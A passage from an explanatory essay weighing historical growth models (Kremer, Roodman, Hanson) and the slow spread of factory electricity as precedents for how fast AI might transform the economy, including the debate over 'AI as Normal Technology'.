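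Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another before about 1500 and so had to rely on their own inventions. If population drives invention, the regions that began with more land and more people should have ended up with better technology and denser populations, and Kremer found that they did. There are very few such regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. Still, the comparison is direct evidence that population drives invention, which a good fit to world population cannot provide.

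Kremer's theory explains both why population grew hyperbolically and why that growth would end, so he did not forecast an infinite population. In the fuller version of the model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise. Richer people eventually have fewer children, and population growth slows.

### Roodman's model of world output

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, instead of population. He presented his analysis as an outside view, meant to challenge the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less.

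*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a companion essay, uses simple arithmetic to show how reinvestment can speed up growth. In its example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output in the first generation. It reinvests enough to add each generation's output to every input. If technology stays fixed, the other inputs double each generation and output goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. If technology grows as well, the other inputs also become more productive, and output goes from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764.

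The statistical model has a single variable:

growth rate of y = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is gross world product, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential on average. If B is 1, the curve is the simple hyperbola. If B is above zero, growth accelerates and, without the shocks, output reaches infinity in finite time once growth has taken hold. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time the world economy becomes about 3.5 times as large.

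The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects persist because an economy that loses a third of its people also loses their future ideas. Roodman ran the model many times from 10,000 BC. In one simulated history, output exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it had not exploded by AD 5000. The median explosion date was 1527. When he started the model from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side.

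That range is narrow because it leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is whether the model has the right form. It does account for random events and for imprecise estimates of the model's four parameters. The model's probability that output will never explode, about 1 in 10^69, leaves out the same uncertainty. Such a small probability implies more confidence about the world economy than anyone should have, and more than Roodman has.

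He also tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and comparing the next output figure with simulated histories. If the model were right, the actual figures should be scattered across the simulated range with no pattern. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and every figure since 1990 has been low in the simulated range. So the economy grew faster in the nineteenth century than earlier history implied, and it has grown more slowly than implied in recent decades.

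The recent shortfall in growth greatly affects the forecast date. A smooth curve with an exponent of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019, but the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. Tom Davidson, who analysed the model while working with Roodman, tried adjusting it to match actual growth, though he did not consider the adjusted versions better models. The original gave a median date of 2043 for the first year of 30 percent growth. That date moves to about 2075 if current growth is 3.5 percent, and to 2110 or later if it is 2 percent, as in the richest countries.

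Roodman concluded that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It might shoot up, plunge or do some of both, and if long-run patterns continue, he considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth. He did not conclude that output will become infinite, or that anything in particular will happen in 2047. He points out that innovations take time to spread, which alone rules out infinite output, and that the model ignores natural resources. When he added resources that the economy uses up, a simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

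That conclusion is much easier to defend than the date, but much less useful to a forecaster because it gives no probability for either outcome.

### How much the early data can bear

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tested the hyperbolic growth hypothesis, which holds that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. Growth did increase in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as a smooth hyperbola.

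Part of the problem is that most of the early figures are little better than guesses. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

A small error in the population estimates is enough to change the result. In Kremer's data, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth increases from 0.037 percent a year in the first period to 0.061 percent in the second. If there were really 230 million people in AD 1, the two rates would be equal, and if there were 255 million, growth would have slowed. Historians cannot confidently rule out errors of that size.

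Different data sets also provide little independent confirmation. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's population atlas for the years before 1500. Kremer used the same atlas, and DeLong combined Kremer's population figures with Maddison's income estimates. For most of history, output figures are little more than population figures anyway. Roodman's series, for example, begins with 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

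Kremer anticipated some of this criticism. He argued that random errors in the population figures should make acceleration harder to detect, because an underestimate in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast. He also noted that McEvedy and Jones seemed to think population rose in steps after major inventions and then levelled off, a view that would not bias their guesses towards a hyperbola. He got similar results from three other data sets. These points address the charge of bias, but they can't make up for missing information.

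Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a hypothesis. Garfinkel mainly tested whether B is 1, since Kremer and the engineers had found values near 1. But growth accelerates, and the curve still reaches infinity, whenever B is above zero, so rejecting a value of 1 does not show that growth was steady.

This is correct and answers one simple objection to the curve, but the early evidence is still weak. Garfinkel estimated the exponent from population data up to 1700 and found a plausible range of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data fit steady growth as well as moderate acceleration. Most of the evidence for a positive exponent therefore comes from the last few centuries.

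The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for AD 1 may be too poor to use. But he argued that discarding them should make people more uncertain, not lead them to favour a single transition over continuous acceleration. Growth was clearly faster after 1500 than before, and it kept accelerating for several centuries, a period with better data. Christiano also thought that a model with a few long periods of steady growth, separated by jumps, needed more parameters than a smooth curve and fitted the period after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would look like continuous acceleration while it was happening.

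Karnofsky's best guess, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, is that the record fits accelerating growth reasonably but ambiguously. That seems fair for the whole period. The record since 1500 strongly supports acceleration, but it covers only one Industrial Revolution, so we can't tell from it whether such accelerations happen regularly. Roodman himself has since said that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, which may all be over.

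### The broken loop

Growth has stopped accelerating, whatever the exact shape of the curve. The writer Scott Alexander dates the change to around 1960 and explains it with Kremer's loop. For most of history, extra wealth fed more children, and some of those children grew up to invent things. When richer families began to have fewer children, extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors. Industry could still build more machines, but Alexander points out that machines such as tractors can't invent things.

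In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson places the break earlier, around 1880, when birth rates began to fall in the leading economies. The two dates refer to different populations. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a roughly constant 2 percent a year since about 1900, while the world population growth rate kept rising until the 1960s because birth rates in poorer countries fell later.

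Both writers think AI could repair the loop. Their argument has four steps:

1. Growth accelerated because extra output produced extra people, who had extra ideas.
2. Falling birth rates broke the link from output to people, and growth stopped accelerating.
3. AI that can do research would allow people to turn output into researchers again, by building and running more machines.
4. Growth would then accelerate again.

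One objection is that the world has about six times as many people as in 1880, yet the leading economies are growing no faster than they were then. If more people meant faster growth, they should be. The usual answer is that research has become harder, so it takes more researchers to sustain the same rate of growth. For growth to accelerate, the number of researchers has to grow faster and faster, which requires rising output to lead to more researchers.

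In Roodman's equations, whether output explodes depends on how much a fixed amount of research spending adds to technology as technology advances. With his illustrative numbers, output still explodes if that addition falls to as little as 1/512 of its former value each time technology doubles. Using the American data of Bloom and colleagues, he estimates that it falls to about one-eighth, so research gets harder but not nearly hard enough to prevent an explosion.

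That result assumes that output still feeds into population. If population grows independently of output and the other numbers stay the same, the explosion disappears once the value falls below about one-third. One-eighth is well below that, so the same economy settles into steady growth. AI that could do human work would let output increase labour again, which is why the original result matches the one Erdil and Besiroglu derived for an economy that reinvests in AI workers.

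These calculations support the fourth step if AI can replace nearly all human labour. Otherwise, the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti describe would apply. The third step is still largely a prediction, because more spending on AI does not yet buy the equivalent of more independent researchers.

The first step is the most open to historical doubt. Garfinkel suspects that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of invention before the industrial era. Farmers also fed more people by clearing land, acquiring draught animals and adopting crops from elsewhere. If those were the main causes, history is a weaker precedent for a loop driven by ideas. The case for AI could still be sound, but it would have to rest on the growth models.

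Open Philanthropy's report defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, and Davidson concludes that it is "plausible but far from certain" by 2100. He also finds stagnation plausible, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers. Most economists would give explosive growth a much lower chance. In a survey he cites, every expert gave at least a 90 percent chance that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But the organisers showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not ask about advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence about whether AI could restore the loop.

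### Why the curve cannot date the change

The claim about the loop is a causal one about what would probably happen if AI could do the work of researchers. It doesn't predict when AI will be able to. The fitted curve does give a date, but only by assuming that the loop never broke. Davidson makes this objection to using Roodman's model to forecast AI. The model describes how growth behaves while output can produce more inventors, but a forecast of AI has to estimate when that will be true again.

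Even with a known starting date, the curve would be a poor guide to how fast growth would then accelerate. Its exponent reflects a process in which new inventors took about twenty years to grow up and ideas travelled by horse or sailing ship. The speed of an AI feedback loop would depend instead on chips, electricity and experiments, and ancient population estimates provide no information about these.

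Hyperbolic curves with different end dates can fit the same historical data. Yakovenko reports that the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and that all three gave decent fits with only modest changes in the exponent.

Roodman's median of 2047 is also the year in which AI researchers, in the 2023 survey, expected machines to outperform people at every task. The match is a coincidence and shouldn't make anyone more confident in either date, because the two forecasts are about different events. The researchers were guessing when machines will be able to do human work, while Roodman's curve gives a date for infinite output in a world where human population still grows with wealth.

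## Hunting, farming and industry as precedents for a faster stage

World output may have grown through a few *growth modes* rather than along a single accelerating curve. In each mode, the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace for a long period, and between modes it jumps to a much faster pace. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a model of this kind to estimates of world output since two million BC. He concluded that another jump might come within a century, after which the economy could double every couple of weeks.

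### Three modes

Hanson's preferred version has three modes. The table's last column shows how much each mode had raised output by the time the next took over, or by 2000 for industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Became the largest part of the economy | Growth it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | 2 million BC | 480-fold (8.9 doublings) |
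| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | 4856 BC | 190-fold (7.6 doublings) |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold | 2020 | over 580-fold (9.2 doublings) |

Industry's 6.3 years is not the pace of today's economy. The model combines an old mode, x, with a new one, y, by the formula

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a controls how abrupt the change is. If a is 1, the two modes simply add up. A higher value makes the change sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit for farming is 2.4, and Hanson suggests that the change was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For industry it is only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and better factories improved farming. On this account the Industrial Revolution is still under way, and growth has yet to reach its full speed.

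The model's average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the model should fit better, because it has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two.

The forecast then runs as follows:

1. The world economy has grown in modes, each with a steady doubling time.
2. At least twice, a new mode has taken over that grew more than a hundred times as fast as the old one.
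3. A still faster mode is possible.
4. The next change will resemble the earlier ones, both in how much growth comes before it and in how much faster the new mode is.
5. So a mode that doubles output in weeks may well begin within a century.

Dividing 6.3 years by 144 gives 2.3 weeks, and dividing by 246 gives 1.3 weeks. Hanson also treats the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so growth during the hunting era was 152 times as fast, and another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of 2.1 weeks.

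### From weeks to years

These three results are close together, but other versions of the forecast differ widely. Hanson (1998) announced the idea on a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, with a forecast doubling time of between one month and four years. The abstract of Hanson's later version gives a doubling time of days.

Much of the difference comes from how Hanson models the Industrial Revolution. He also tried adding the modes together. That version cannot produce a gradual change, so it needs two steps to reach the present, one to a doubling time of 58 years and another to 15 years. The second step is only a fourfold speed-up, and another like it would give a doubling time of about four years. This version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent, so the data aren't enough to choose between the two.

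| Description of the Industrial Revolution | Speed-ups carried forward | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One gradual change, to 6.3 years | 144 to 246 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| One change, to 15 years | 60 to 250 | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| One change, to 19 years (the pace from 2000 to 2019) | 48 to 246 | 4 weeks to 5 months |
| Two changes, to 58 and then 15 years | 4 to 267 | 3 weeks to 4 years |

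Hanson mixed two of these descriptions in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He used a current doubling time of 15 years and a 60- to 250-fold speed-up, and forecast a doubling time of a week to a month. Those figures give three weeks to three months. His forecast would require a current doubling time of about six years.

World output has fallen behind the fitted curve and has not been catching up. Had the curve held after 2000, output would have risen about 2.7-fold by 2019, with growth nearing 6 percent a year, but it only doubled. The bottom three rows are therefore better supported than the top one, which is the source of the most startling forecasts.

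Other writers use the same history to forecast slower growth. In Hear This Idea (2024), Besiroglu describes the Industrial Revolution as a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate, perhaps slightly more. Another tenfold rise would cut a 15-year doubling time to 18 months. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* puts annual growth below a hundredth of a percent in the stone age, at a fraction of a percent under farming and in single digits under industry. The next stage would then bring double-digit growth and a doubling time measured in years (about seven at 10 percent a year).

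Even if everyone agreed on the top row, two speed-ups are too few to show how much speed-ups vary. The figures of 246 and 144 are fairly close, but that may be chance. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95 percent range for the next one, based on only these two cases, runs from about one-half to 68,000. That range extends from a new mode slower than industry to an economy that doubles in under an hour.

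Adding the jump from brain growth to hunting narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks. But Hanson concedes that brain growth is not obviously growth in output, so most of the apparent precision comes from the jump least comparable to the others.

### When the next mode would begin

The date is even less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson revised the paper in 2000. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode arrives in 2072. Hanson also tried counting only the growth of the new mode's own part of the economy while that part was the largest, which gives 2067 or 2075, or 2120 based on brain growth.

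In the 2008 article, Hanson wrote that by the simplest count we seem "already overdue". But a missed date might equally mean the rule is wrong, and two earlier cases are too few to tell. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern in timing or speed, though he considers the extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

Hanson tested the method by using only data up to 1900. His preferred version then forecast a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century; the actual rise was 37-fold. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time was almost unchanged, at 6.4 years, but it put the date at which industry becomes the larger part of the economy at 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model is less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

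Hanson (1998) reached a different date in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* by analyzing the supply of and demand for investment. Historical trends then suggested a fast mode in roughly 150 years, whereas the mailing-list announcement, sent the same month that the paper appeared, gave a figure of about 50. More recently, in the interview *Robin Hanson on cultural evolution*, he has worried that innovation will grind to a halt if population declines. If a new mode can't begin until the economy reaches a certain size, a falling population could delay it for a very long time.

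### Whether hunting and farming were modes at all

The first premise is weakest for the hunting era, which supplies one of the two jumps. The model relies on only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

Hunter-gatherer populations did not grow steadily. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, report that most of the recent groups they reviewed grew by 1 to 2 percent a year. At 1 percent, a hundred people would become billions in less than 2,000 years, so earlier populations must have repeatedly grown and crashed. In tax records from the Sámi of northern Finland, for example, the number of taxpayers rose quickly before 1645, then collapsed within ten years while communities complained of hunger and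 a lack of game.

A doubling time of 224,000 years could still be right as an average over these booms and crashes. But Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that the long-run size of a foraging population follows what the environment can support. They add that the prehistoric parts of global population curves are "usually assumed rather than inferred from data". If so, the hunting mode may reflect changes in climate and habitat more than an economy that kept improving.

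Farming may not have caused the next jump either. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) used the number of dated archaeological remains to estimate population. They found that it grew about 0.04 percent a year over most of the past 12,000 years, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. Societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period.

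*Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, however, describes a study of 200 cemeteries that found an abrupt rise in births after farming began. In the Levant, births per woman rose from an estimated 4.5 to 10. The population would not grow faster if deaths rose as much as births, so both findings could be true.

Growth after 10,000 BC was far faster than the average before it, whatever the cause. But if a warmer climate caused much of this first jump, the jump is a poor precedent for how much an invention such as AI can speed up growth.

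### Change without a build-up

If world output follows a hyperbola, slow growth today is evidence against an early explosion, but in a stage model, growth can look ordinary until shortly before the next stage begins.

Suppose a new kind of production starts the year as a millionth of the world economy and doubles every month. After 12 months it has grown 4,096-fold and equals 0.4 percent of the rest of the economy, an increase that could easily be mistaken for normal growth in a good year. Eight months later it is as large as the rest of the economy.

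Hanson illustrates the transition with an economy that comes to double every 2.3 weeks, through a change as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. He sets the first noticeable year at 2041, when the growth rate is 6 percent higher than before, so growth of 4 percent would become 4.24 percent. In 2040 the difference is less than a fifteenth of that. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

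The theory is hard to refute because it predicts decades of steady growth right up to the change. Better evidence would be a small part of the economy that already grows at the speed of the next mode. Hanson's past example is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. AI research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate doubles more than four times a year, could be a present-day example. But Hanson notes that fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, so rapid growth in one sector is at most a weak sign of a new mode.

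History can't establish the third premise, that a faster mode is possible. Hanson supports it with a separate argument about labour. In IEEE Spectrum, he reasons that because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, only something that relieves the shortage of human time could speed up the whole economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of capital in manufacturing, and manufacturing was then under a tenth of American output. Machines able to do most mental work could relieve the shortage, because factories could build them much faster than families can raise and educate human workers.

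Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, also makes this comparison conditional. He considers the farming and industrial revolutions the closest precedents if AI ends up replacing human labour in most domains. The two precedents do not show whether AI will do that, or whether bottlenecks would hold back growth if it did.

### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

The popular version of the argument leaves out hunting and farming and compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told The Guardian that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, he said that "faster" means a decade instead of a century. He multiplied the two tens to get "a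 hundred X" and said even that was probably an underestimate. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, opens by predicting that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did.

Hassabis's figure of one hundred describes impact per year. Ten times the impact in a tenth of the time is a hundred times the annual rate, but only ten times the total. It is also unclear what "impact" measures, and the obvious candidate, productivity, gives a surprisingly modest baseline.

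Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from wages and population. In a farming economy, more people on the same land normally means lower wages. England had almost the same population and the same real wages in 1630 as in 1300, so productivity had probably not changed. After that, both rose together, which requires better methods of production. They estimate that productivity began to grow around 1600, rising 2 percent a decade until 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

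At these rates, English productivity rose only about 40 percent between 1760 and 1860. Fitting this into one decade would take growth of about 3.5 percent a year, well under a third of what MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade requires. "Ten times bigger" could then mean several things:

- If the total rise is ten times as large, or 400 percent, productivity grows about 17 percent a year.
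- If there are ten rises of 40 percent, one after another, it grows 40 percent a year.
- If the speed-up in world growth is ten times as large as the 60-fold one in Hanson's 2008 article, the economy doubles every nine days.

Productivity also understates how much changed in the Industrial Revolution. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output to the falling importance of land, as steam power made energy production less dependent on it. The largest gains came after 1860. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, not rapid productivity growth in the short run. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) also classes AI as a new method of invention. If this is what the two have in common, the precedent suggests a lasting rise in the rate of technological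 progress that might barely show in output for decades.

At Stanford, Hassabis said he was "a little bit astounded" by skeptical economists who ask where AI appears in GDP, and replied that AI is ten times the Industrial Revolution. According to the IMF, Crafts dates the gains from steam to after 1830, so an economist looking for them in 1800 would have found little. Weak growth figures today therefore do not rule out a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But the comparison gives no reason to expect this change to take a decade instead of a century. Its speed depends on whether AI can avoid the delays that held back steam and, later, electricity.

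## Electricity and the argument that AI will spread slowly

American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until after the First World War. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite this delay. The best-known statement of their view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is "akin to a separate species" and expect it to spread as other powerful tools did.

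### Four stages

Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, describe four stages between a new AI method and its full effect on society. The last two make up diffusion.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation, or turning the method into products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps people | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
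| Early adoption by individuals | People creating simple apps | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation by organisations and society | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

Each stage has its own pace, so faster invention alone does not shorten the later ones. An AI system may be able to pass the bar exam on the day its developer releases it, but as Narayanan points out, a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. Someone still has to build a product that lawyers can rely on, and lawyers have to learn when to trust it.

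Later stages can also hold back earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it for real work. Self-driving cars took decades partly because use and improvement depended on each other. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this loop with the scenario in *AI 2027*, where AI advances in relative isolation inside a laboratory.

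Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to unfold "over decades" because, according to the essay, diffusion "is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

### From shafts to wires

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation by comparing the computer with the dynamo, which generates electric current. He observed in *Computer and Dynamo* that anyone looking for the dynamo in the economic statistics in 1900 would not have found it either.

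Around 1900, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to figures from David in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) puts steam's share of that power at about 80 percent. By 1929, 45 years after factories first used electric motors, those motors supplied 78 percent.

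In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power to each machine. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. Many later used *group drive*, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. This saved some energy, but the factory worked much as before.

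The large gains came from *unit drive*, which gave every machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, walls could be lighter and factories could fit on one storey. Managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them, instead of wherever the shaft ran. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured electricity's effect by comparing manufacturing output with the labour and capital used. This measure of productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Over that decade it rose 76 percent in manufacturing, but only 22 percent in the whole private economy and 14 percent in farming.

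Evidence from individual industries supports the view that electricity was an important cause. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause. Capital per unit of output rose in all 17 industry groups between 1899 and 1909 but fell in 15 of them in the 1920s, as one would expect if factories no longer had to install heavy shafts and strong walls. Industries that electrified more also tended to make larger gains in output per unit of capital.

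### Why electrification took so long

According to David and Wright, the largest cause of the delay was that it did not pay owners to replace steam-powered factories that still worked. This is different from slow learning, because an owner who fully understood unit drive might still have waited for the old building to wear out.

Power was also expensive. Electrification gained momentum only after 1914, when large regional power stations brought prices down. The change was partly political, because utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build networks across wider areas.

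The 1920s surge had another cause, largely unrelated to electricity. More than a million Europeans a year had migrated to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws ended this. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers had to use labour more carefully, and a strong economy encouraged them to invest in new plants. David and Wright attribute the size of the surge to electrification combined with this change in the labour market.

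Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright think British firms caught up quickly because they could copy a mature technology instead of repeating the pioneers' mistakes. But productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. American industry had more suitable managers and a better supply of high-school graduates, who could learn new routines on the factory floor. So fast adoption did not guarantee large gains, and electricity did not always take as long to spread as it had in America.

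David and Wright were themselves wary of using the comparison to forecast. They thought it could show that disappointment with computers was premature, but not that a surge in productivity was bound to come, let alone that computers would spread at the same pace as the dynamo.

### The argument applied to AI

As a forecast about AI, the argument from electricity runs as follows:

1. Factories gained little from electricity for decades because owners had to reorganise them first.
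2. Firms will also have to reorganise to gain much from AI.
3. AI will not be able to do this reorganising, or remove the obstacles to it, much faster than people can.
4. So AI will take decades to transform the economy.

The history only partly supports the claim about factories, since expensive power and cheap labour also contributed to the delay. The first of these causes no longer applies to AI. Cheap power arrived about 30 years after the first factory motors, whereas the price of using a language model of a given ability fell several hundredfold in less than three years.

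AI also reaches firms over existing networks, so it should spread faster than electricity at first. But reorganizing a factory around electricity was harder than wiring it. A company that gives its staff an AI subscription and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old drive shaft and left the rest of the factory as it was.

### Access and reorganised work

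AI use looks much more widespread when surveys count people than when they count hours. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Both ends of this range are exactly a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate seems to assume that people are 25 percent more productive while using AI. On that assumption, even using AI in every working hour would produce only a one-time productivity gain of 25 percent. Productivity in American manufacturing rose three times as much in the 1920s alone. Agents that finish whole tasks by themselves could add much more, but the calculation shows that a firm gains little from slightly speeding up its existing routines.

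Jones and Tonetti reach a similar result for the whole economy. They calculate that if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened, however much the machines improved at their existing tasks. The IMF notes that steam, electricity and computing each required firms to reorganise, so it would be surprising if AI did not.

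The table compares technologies by the number of years since factories first used them or companies first sold them to the mass market.

| Technology | Years | Extent of use in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in factories | 16 | under 5 percent of factory power |
| Electricity in factories | 35 | just over 50 percent of factory power |
| Electricity in factories | 45 | nearly 80 percent of factory power |
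| Personal computers | 3 | 20 percent of adults |
| Generative AI | 2 | 40 percent of adults |
| Generative AI | 2 | 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours |

Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing AI's spread with that of personal computers because the comparison ignores how much people use each technology and how much more a computer cost. Hours worked with AI are a better match for figures on factory power, since both measure how much of production depends on the technology. By that standard, AI may have come about as far in two years as factory electricity did in 16. This counts against the view that AI is spreading no faster than earlier technologies, although people can work with AI without any reorganisation of the workplace.

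The internet is a more recent precedent for a slow transformation. Narayanan observes that most knowledge work now depends on it, which would have sounded absurd when the internet was new. The change took a few decades and devastated some professions, but in his view it had only small effects on productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later insisted, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "deployment is not diffusion". A developer can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but we can't infer from this how many use it, for how long, or for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day.

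This example also counts against the argument that AI will spread slowly. The guide reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to one automatically. Changing the default setting would not have removed the obstacle if it had been users' habits or the structure of their workplaces. Some barriers to diffusion are product faults that a developer can fix in a single release.

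The guide also plays down ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months as a rush of curious early adopters, noting that the total had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. Growth had slowed sharply but was still fast by historical standards. By comparison, electricity's share of factory power doubled about every six years between 1900 and 1919.

Surveys of professionals are just as hard to interpret. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but many only for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on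 a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The gap between 76 and 12 percent probably has more to do with how the questions were worded and which doctors were surveyed than with the pace of change.

By May 2026 AI had not visibly affected broad economic figures. Derek Thompson, a journalist who thinks AI's dangers may well be abnormal, accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that its effect on jobs so far looked normal. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, summarises his evidence: economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In November Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

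These observations fit both a slow transformation and the early years of a fast one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the premise that AI's effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. The effects may be gradual only at first, as they would be at the start of a new growth mode. Ordinary growth in 2026 is good evidence against forecasts that the economy would have changed by then, but weak evidence about the economy in 2035.

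### Whether AI can reorganise a firm

The comparison with electricity is weakest in its claim that AI cannot do the reorganising. A motor could not design a new factory or teach the workforce to run it, but AI might do both. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason AI could not learn to do anything a person can, including manage other AIs. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing a job, then use the recordings to train the next model.

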